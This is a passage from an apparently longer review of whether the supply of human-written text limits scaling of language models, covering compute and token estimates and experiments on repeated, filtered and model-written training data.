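Many leading models use much less training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

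Solving the equation for D gives the number of tokens that training runs of these sizes would need. The last row uses the forecast in *AI in 2030* for the largest models of 2030.

| Training run | Operations | Compute-optimal | Overtrained 5 times | Overtrained 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 183 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 91 trillion | 408 trillion |
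| GPT-6 Astra | 10^27 | 58 trillion | 129 trillion | 577 trillion |
| Largest run forecast for 2030 | 10^29 | 577 trillion | 1,291 trillion | 5,774 trillion |

GPT-6 Astra would exceed the effective stock only if OpenAI had overtrained it by a factor of more than 27, to over 540 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han estimate about 2,000 tokens per parameter for frontier models, which would put it well over the limit. If that estimate holds for this model, OpenAI must have used other data besides public human text, or repeated that text more than Epoch AI allows for. Most Claude models would stay within the stock even at 2,000 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's compute forecast implies that by 2030 even a compute-optimal run would need nearly twice the stock.

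These thresholds are rough. Because C grows with the square of D, a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens corresponds to 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 operations for a compute-optimal run. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also uncertain at this scale. At least for Claude, the operation counts include later training as well, so less compute goes to pretraining and less text is needed.

The equation assumes a model trains only on text and is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. If a mixture-of-experts model needs 20 tokens for each of its *total* parameters, rather than its active ones, it will use up text as fast as an overtrained dense model. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, k would be about 11.

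### Data or compute as the tighter limit

In a discussion of *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, an Epoch AI staff member described a "soft consensus" among staff that data would probably not be a big obstacle compared with compute, because machine-written text and more data-efficient methods would make up for the shortage. The commenter added that this was more intuition than rigorous research. Epoch polled some of its members in 2022, and they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at about 20%. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 10% chance that insufficient data would cause scaling to stagnate.

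The 2024 study cites a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, so developers can generate enough synthetic data, whatever its value for training. The study also reports that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given performance by about 60% a year. Nobody knows how much of that gain came from learning more from each token, and only that part would help a developer who is short of text.

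A developer could also stop adding text and keep enlarging the model, though such models would be expensive to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve performance by as much as a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training would, before progress levelled off. The refitted Chinchilla constants give a slightly lower ceiling. At the compute-optimal point, the penalty for limited model size makes up about half of the reducible loss, so even an infinitely large model could only halve that loss. With unlimited text, about 50 times the compute would achieve the same reduction.

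A contributor to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, another online discussion, is less optimistic. They think there is plausibly already somewhat too little text for the compute available in 2026, even with repetition, and that there will likely be far too little for the compute available in 2028 to 2030. They are not confident in this, because their assumptions about data efficiency come from published research that almost always assumed unlimited data. Laboratories that have since spent years looking for ways around a shortage may have found some and kept them secret.

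## Experiments on repeated, filtered and synthetic data

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the same text again, keep more of what filters usually discard, or use a model to generate more. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly on models far smaller than the leading ones, and a method that doubles the value of text for a small model may do little for a large one.

### The value of a repeated token

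In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out what a model gains from training on the same text more than once. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters. One of the largest, with 8.7 billion, was trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

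The team replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with D′, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. They assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the repeats gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a constant that sets how slowly repeats lose their value. The fit gave R* = 15.39, which means that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. If a model sees 1 trillion tokens four times, then R = 3 and

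D′ = 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = 3.73 trillion

The developer processes 4 trillion tokens and gets the benefit of 3.73 trillion fresh ones. Sixteen epochs would be worth 10.6 trillion fresh tokens, and no number of epochs would be worth more than 16.4 trillion.

The constant depends heavily on how the models are trained. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same equation to the 2023 runs and to their own new runs. They varied the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages a model from memorizing its data. The last three columns show how many trillion fresh tokens 1 trillion distinct tokens are worth.

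| Runs behind the fit | R* | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 runs, original fit | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| 2023 runs, refitted in 2026 | 23.8 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
| New runs, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| New runs, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

All the fits agree that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text, but the upper limit varies almost threefold.

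The equation also has a structural flaw. It allows repeats to become worthless but never harmful, whereas a model that sees the same text too often overfits: it memorizes the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff's team left most such runs out of their fit. Lovelace and colleagues instead count every repeated token as fresh and add a penalty to the loss, which in its simplest form is

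P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the supply of distinct text grows. In the paper's own runs with standard weight decay, this version explains 95% of the variation in loss among models trained for several epochs, compared with 58% for the 2023 equation. Making weight decay ten times stronger reduced P by about 70%.

The two laws lead to different advice. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended spending extra compute on more epochs rather than on a larger model. Lovelace's team traced this recommendation to the constants for the basic scaling law, which the 2023 study had fitted to DeepMind's runs instead of its own. With corrected constants, the recommendation reverses. They then used each law to choose a model for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, and trained both. The model chosen with the 2023 law had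 950 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 19.3 after seven epochs. The one chosen with the new law had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 17.7 after three.

### Repetition in large models

Larger models overfit sooner on the same amount of text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of several sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near four at every size, so a large model can tolerate repetition if it has enough distinct text.

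The order of repetition matters too. Showing the model each chunk several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset before repeating it, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, which is a large increase. (Bits per byte measures loss per byte of text instead of per token.) Code also tolerated less repetition than prose.

Frontier models are heavily overtrained, and researchers disagree about whether this makes repetition more or less useful. Chai and Xiong calculated how many epochs it takes before repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. That number rose from four or five at 20 tokens per parameter to about ten at 300. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found instead that repeated tokens lose value faster as the number of tokens per parameter rises, and also as models grow.

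The two formulas give very different results at the scale of frontier models. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 200 trillion tokens by repeating 12 trillion distinct tokens about 17 times. This is the ratio of training tokens to parameters that Patel and Han estimate for leading models. Extrapolating Chai and Xiong's formula makes the 12 trillion tokens worth about 106 trillion fresh ones, while Qin's formula makes them worth about 15 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock counts each distinct token three or four times, which falls between the two.

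Neither formula is reliable at that size, because both come from models with at most 600 million parameters. Chai and Xiong think the formulas disagree because the methods differed. Qin's team inferred the value of repeats from a fitted scaling law, and where more data barely changes the loss, a small error in the loss produces a large error in the estimated amount of data. Chai and Xiong avoided this problem by comparing repeated runs directly with measured single-epoch runs. But they used no weight decay, while Qin's team tuned it, so their models may have overfitted more than a developer's would.

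Almost all these experiments also used dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit faster on repeated text, whatever its subject. Developers who use mixture-of-experts models may therefore gain less from repeating data than the experiments on dense models suggest.

### Scarce text and ample compute

Most scaling research looks for the way to reach a given loss with the least compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. Adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse under standard settings, but with weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual, the loss kept falling as the models grew.

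Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, worked better still. The standard method would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The team estimates that this multiple would rise to 5.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but a developer can use one to generate text and train a single small model on it. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way on the output of eight others kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

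A test on mathematics started from an existing model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks. A single copy trained with the original settings on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

Kim and colleagues predict that their savings would persist with larger datasets, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3. Their models were also very large for the amount of text, with 1.4 billion parameters for 200 million tokens, or one-seventh of a token per parameter. Frontier developers instead overtrain their models, so to benefit fully they would have to train much larger models first and then distill them into smaller ones.

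Diffusion language models offer another way to use more compute on the same text. An ordinary (autoregressive) model learns to predict each token from those before it. Most diffusion models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Training hides different tokens in each epoch, so the same passage gives the model a new prediction task each time.

Ni, Liu and colleagues found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) that diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones when distinct text was scarce and training lasted long enough. In their largest comparison, both models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained for about 1.5 trillion tokens, drawn from only 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code. A smaller diffusion model, trained repeatedly on 1 billion tokens, scored more than 33% on MMLU, which is impressive for so little text, though random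 guessing would score 25%. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports a similar crossover once a run uses enough compute.

The advantage disappears when text is plentiful. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues estimate that with a single epoch, diffusion models need two to five times as much data as autoregressive ones for the same compute. They also predict that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on 1 trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its loss began to rise. That would take roughly 6.6 × 10^25 operations, a very large amount of compute for such a small model. The prediction doesn't measure how much fresh text those epochs would replace.

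The benefit may not require a new kind of model. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that autoregressive models can do as well with similar random disruption and weight decay. In the experiments on super data learners, by contrast, adding noise helped autoregressive models but did not close the gap with diffusion models. If autoregressive models can catch up, developers could get more from scarce text without giving up designs they already know how to train at scale.

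### Filtering

Filtering improves the average quality of text but reduces the amount. Patel and Han tried to measure how much improvements in data had contributed to pretraining. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

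Patel and Han compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed set of text would have favoured models trained on similar text. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the improvements in models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

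The experiment shows the value of better text, not of more text, because even the oldest dataset was large enough for the run. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations uses only about 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. The run uses about a hundred-millionth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra's training run.

Patel and Han themselves doubt that the result carries over to large models. A small model has limited capacity and does worse if some of it is used up on poor text, whereas a large one may be able to learn what is useful from a mixture. A large run also needs far more text, and a developer who filters strictly would have to repeat what remains for dozens of epochs. Better model designs mattered mostly because they made very large training runs possible, and tests at a small, fixed budget cannot measure that benefit.

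*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) is cited for the claim that strict filtering with many epochs gives worse results. Mohri's team trained dense models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, with and without filters. On the smallest sample, 670 million tokens, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. The raw text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters.

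Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually lowered the larger models' loss, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Text that looks normal but states falsehoods should be more harmful. In a small check of Common Crawl, the team found far more documents supporting the correct answers to exam questions than contradicting them.

These results do not yet justify abandoning filters. For a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook text from a filter that keeps 13% after about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three epochs on 2 billion tokens and ten on 10 billion. Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the crossover would take about 10^30 operations. That is about a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra and ten times Epoch AI's forecast for the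 largest training run of 2030. The projection covers a 24,000-fold increase in text, so it could be far off, but Mohri and colleagues also expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that unfiltered text seen once was better than strictly filtered text repeated many times, and that something in between was probably best. Looser filters could therefore enlarge the usable stock well before 10^30 operations. The possible gain is limited, though, because Epoch AI already counts about a fifth of the indexed web as usable in its estimate. Using all of it would increase distinct text only about fivefold.

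Developers can also replace some prose with code. Muennighoff and colleagues made Python code up to half of the training data for models with 4.2 billion parameters and found no decline in performance on 19 language tasks. They estimated that doubling a dataset with code and repeating it for four epochs would be about as good as having eight times as much text. The models were trained on only 84 billion tokens, however, and a developer who already uses large amounts of code has less to gain.

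Small tests can mislead developers who are choosing a mixture of data. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a trial run and the full run may repeat a dataset at very different rates, even if the dataset makes up the same share of both. Suppose 10% of the training text comes from a collection of 10 billion high-quality tokens. A trial on 10 billion tokens uses a tenth of the collection, with no repetition. A full run on 10 trillion tokens goes through the whole collection 100 times. The trial would show the collection's quality but not the damage from repeating it.

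### Text written by models

Synthetic data can mean existing text rewritten by a model, new text composed by a model, or problems whose answers a program can check. Rewriting presents the same facts in different words, so it may help a model learn them more thoroughly, but it adds few new ones. New text can pass on whatever the model that wrote it has learned, including its mistakes. For checkable problems, the program adds information the model lacked by identifying which answers are right.

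The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that quality deteriorates over the generations when each model trains on the output of the one before. A model produces unusual material less often than people do, so its successor sees less of it, and rare knowledge gradually disappears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that models avoid collapse if developers add synthetic text to the original human text instead of replacing it. Kim and colleagues note that those comparisons held neither compute nor the amount of data equal, so the results don't show how much synthetic text helps.

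In a more direct test, Kim's team had a 300-million-parameter model generate text without a prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The second model reached a clearly lower loss than the first instead of collapsing, although the mixture contained no new human text. The team suggests that the new model in effect combines what two separately trained models learned, much like a small ensemble. The experiment covers one generation and a very small dataset, so it doesn't show that a developer could repeat the process indefinitely.

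Rewriting has produced large gains in some controlled comparisons. According to Qin and colleagues, Maini's team found in 2024 that rewriting web pages in more structured styles made pretraining about three times as fast. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared web text, rewritten web text, synthetic textbooks and mixtures of natural and synthetic text by training about 600 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Mixtures with about 30% rewritten text sped up training by a factor of 5 to 10, according to Qin's summary.

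A speed-up means that a model reaches a given loss with less training, which is different from having a larger supply of text. It may happen because the rewritten text is cleaner. The 2025 comparison used unfiltered web pages as its baseline, so a good filter might provide part of the gain too. Testing whether rewriting gets around a data wall requires fixing the amount of human text and comparing rewriting that text with repeating it.

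Qin and colleagues compared rewriting with repetition in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. A 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote each document up to 16 times, as questions, mathematics, encyclopedia text, lists of frequently asked questions or tables. At 20 tokens per parameter, models below about 50 million parameters could extend the original text further with rewriting than with repetition, but repetition was better above about 190 million. Extrapolating the trend, the team predicts that rewriting stops helping at around 7 billion parameters.

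That prediction would be bad news for frontier developers, but it depends on one small rewriting model. A 7-billion-parameter model may learn little from text rewritten by a model a quarter of its size, and more from a stronger model's text. Qin's team also tested rewriting and repetition separately, so combining them might work better than either alone. They didn't count the compute used for rewriting, which makes the method look more efficient than it is.

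None of these comparisons includes problems with checkable answers, which avoid some of the difficulties. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, or use software to verify a mathematical proof, and discard whatever fails. The supply of such problems has no obvious limit, and developers can also use them to train models with reinforcement learning. But automatic checks work best for code and mathematics. They can't make up for a shortage of text about history or everyday life, because no program can reliably be used to check whether a new statement about those subjects is true.

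Little is publicly known about how developers use synthetic data. Kim and colleagues note that many small models now learn from larger ones during pretraining. This makes good models cheaper to run, but it doesn't explain where the largest models get their text. Patel and Han write that the leading laboratories obviously use synthetic data widely, but they give no quantities and did not test it themselves. If synthetic data turned out to add little, they would expect the main source of progress in pretraining to run out, because developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so far. They say they have no particular reason to think this is happening.
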